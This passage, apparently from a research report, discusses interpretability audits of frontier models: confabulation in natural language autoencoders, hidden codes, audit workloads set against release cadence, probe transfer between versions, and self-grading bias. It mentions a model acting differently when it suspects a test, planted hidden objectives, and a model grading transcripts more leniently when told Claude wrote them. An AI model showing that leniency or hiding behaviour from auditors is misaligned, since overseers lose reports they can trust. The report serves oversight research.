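The reconstruction score r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A publicly released NLA that describes the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 scored 0.84. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed, so most specific claims could be false with little effect on the score.

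Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test is insensitive. When a topic was known to be present in the activation, a related check detected it only 28% of the time. If the main test were equally insensitive, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

In small artificial examples, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on but a separately trained one couldn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in Claude's NLAs, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE. But paraphrasing preserves false claims, so that test could miss a code of the kind Dingeto found.

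Even with a perfect reconstructor, reconstruction training would not reward some useful information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, pointing left, right, up and down. The text "horizontal" rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the best possible reconstruction error is the same with or without the text. The paper's alternative training method rewards such information, and it slowed the growth of false claims in three models.

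Lek and colleagues also had a language model compare NLA texts with the passages the target model had been reading. In four released NLAs, 76% to 93% of claims contradicted the passage or had no support in it. The texts were still informative enough for another model, which saw only the NLA text, to pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

The evidence on whether training makes false claims more common is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers started an NLA on implausible claims. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, so reconstruction was only slightly better with the plausible version.

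However, the figure of 76% to 93% counts any claim that the passage doesn't state or imply, which could include a correct report that the model suspected a test. Auditors are looking for such claims but can't check them against the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes over details, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming important findings by another method. If that method is an attribution graph, each confirmation could take a person hours.

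### Audit time and release intervals

The time available for an audit depends on how often developers release models. Anthropic's system cards (2026) are dated 28 May for Claude Opus 4.8, 30 June for Claude Sonnet 5 and 24 July for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5 must have come out between the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because the earlier card names Mythos Preview as Anthropic's most capable model and the later one compares Opus 5 with Fable 5. That makes at least six releases in 165 days, or one every 33 days on average.

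Google released models even faster in autumn 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted four in seven weeks, about 16 days apart on average.

A full-time employee works about 180 hours in 33 days and 90 hours in 16. The table shows how many people an auditor would need to finish various tasks between releases, based on the times per task from earlier sections.

| Task | Hours of work | People needed in 33 days | People needed in 16 days |
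|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 50 short prompts | 150 | 1 | 2 |
| Look over 34,000 features flagged by a machine | 440 | 3 | 5 |
| Estimate a dictionary's average error rate | 1,230 | 7 | 14 |
| Check each of 34 million features once | 20 million | 113,000 | 227,000 |

A large developer could easily fit the sampling and screening tasks into its schedule, as well as a three-day investigation like the blind audit, but not a full inventory. The table leaves out the time to train an SAE or NLA and to fix any problems. Training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and a frontier model would need far more computation.

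An auditor can gain time by starting before the model is finished. The internal analyses of Mythos Preview used various early versions, and all the activations in the NLA analysis of Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot. But training continues after the audit, and Anthropic warns that the behaviours it found in early versions of Mythos Preview may not represent the final model.

### Whether descriptions carry over to a new version

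Auditors could keep up more easily if they could reuse old descriptions. Dingeto tested reuse with probes on small models still in training. Within 1,500 further training steps, the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance. The information was still there, but the directions representing it had moved. A simple linear correction restored the probes in all nine cases. Fitting it required only running the same texts through the old and new versions, with no human judgements. Dingeto cites another study that found the same pattern in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

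When an existing model is updated, an auditor might therefore be able to realign the old directions and keep the descriptions of what activates them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions fine-tuned from the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

Descriptions of a feature's effect are less likely to stay accurate. In Mythos Preview, individual features' effects on behaviour often changed during post-training. A feature might therefore keep responding to the same texts while its influence on the model's actions changed, so an auditor would have to repeat the intervention experiments for each important feature.

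Auditors would normally train a new SAE for a model trained from scratch. Most descriptions of individual features would probably need redoing, since even retraining an SAE on the same model changes many of its features. Judgements about which concepts appear in which texts could still be reused. Auditors could estimate what share of any reused descriptions still hold by checking a random sample.

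### The debate over keeping up

In a 2025 essay, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He considered it unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding them. He called for more researchers, disclosure of safety practices, and export controls on chips, which might give interpretability an extra year or two. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

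The case for Amodei's optimism rests mainly on how fast the methods have improved, from a few readable neurons to dictionaries with tens of millions of features. The 2026 audits add to that case because they found things that the models' outputs alone didn't reveal. They can't show that auditors detect *most* problems, because nobody knows how many there are. Amodei also estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them.

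Some interpretability researchers doubt that these methods can show with high confidence that a very capable model is safe. They point out that current tools miss things, that researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, and that failing to find deception doesn't prove its absence. It's also unclear whether an auditor would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. These researchers still want interpretability as one safeguard among several, since even an unreliable audit helps if it catches problems that behavioural tests miss.

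The evidence on SAEs and NLAs supports these doubts about present methods, but it doesn't rule out better ones, particularly if AI systems help invent them.

In one online discussion, a participant argued that interpretability scales badly because larger models require more human work, and proposed automating everything except the final step of making sense of the results. Another replied that machines could supply enough labour only once they could automate AI research. Auditors would then have plenty of help, this participant argued, but until then developers would get more from scaling up models nobody understands.

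Human effort rises with model size if auditors check every feature, but not if they only estimate an average error rate. There is growing evidence that machines can do much of the auditing before they can automate research entirely. Agents already investigate flagged transcripts, and some have found a planted objective on their own. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 investigations, far more than people could conduct by hand between releases.

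When AI does the auditing, it may share the faults of the model it audits. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the card's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of its target. Anthropic tested for one form of this bias by asking Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of bad behaviour. The model was more lenient when told that Claude had written them, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10.

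That test can't detect mistakes that a model makes regardless of who wrote the transcript. Blind audits could detect them if researchers planted many different flaws and compared auditing agents from several developers. Recording the human hours spent on each audit would also show how much work the agents save.
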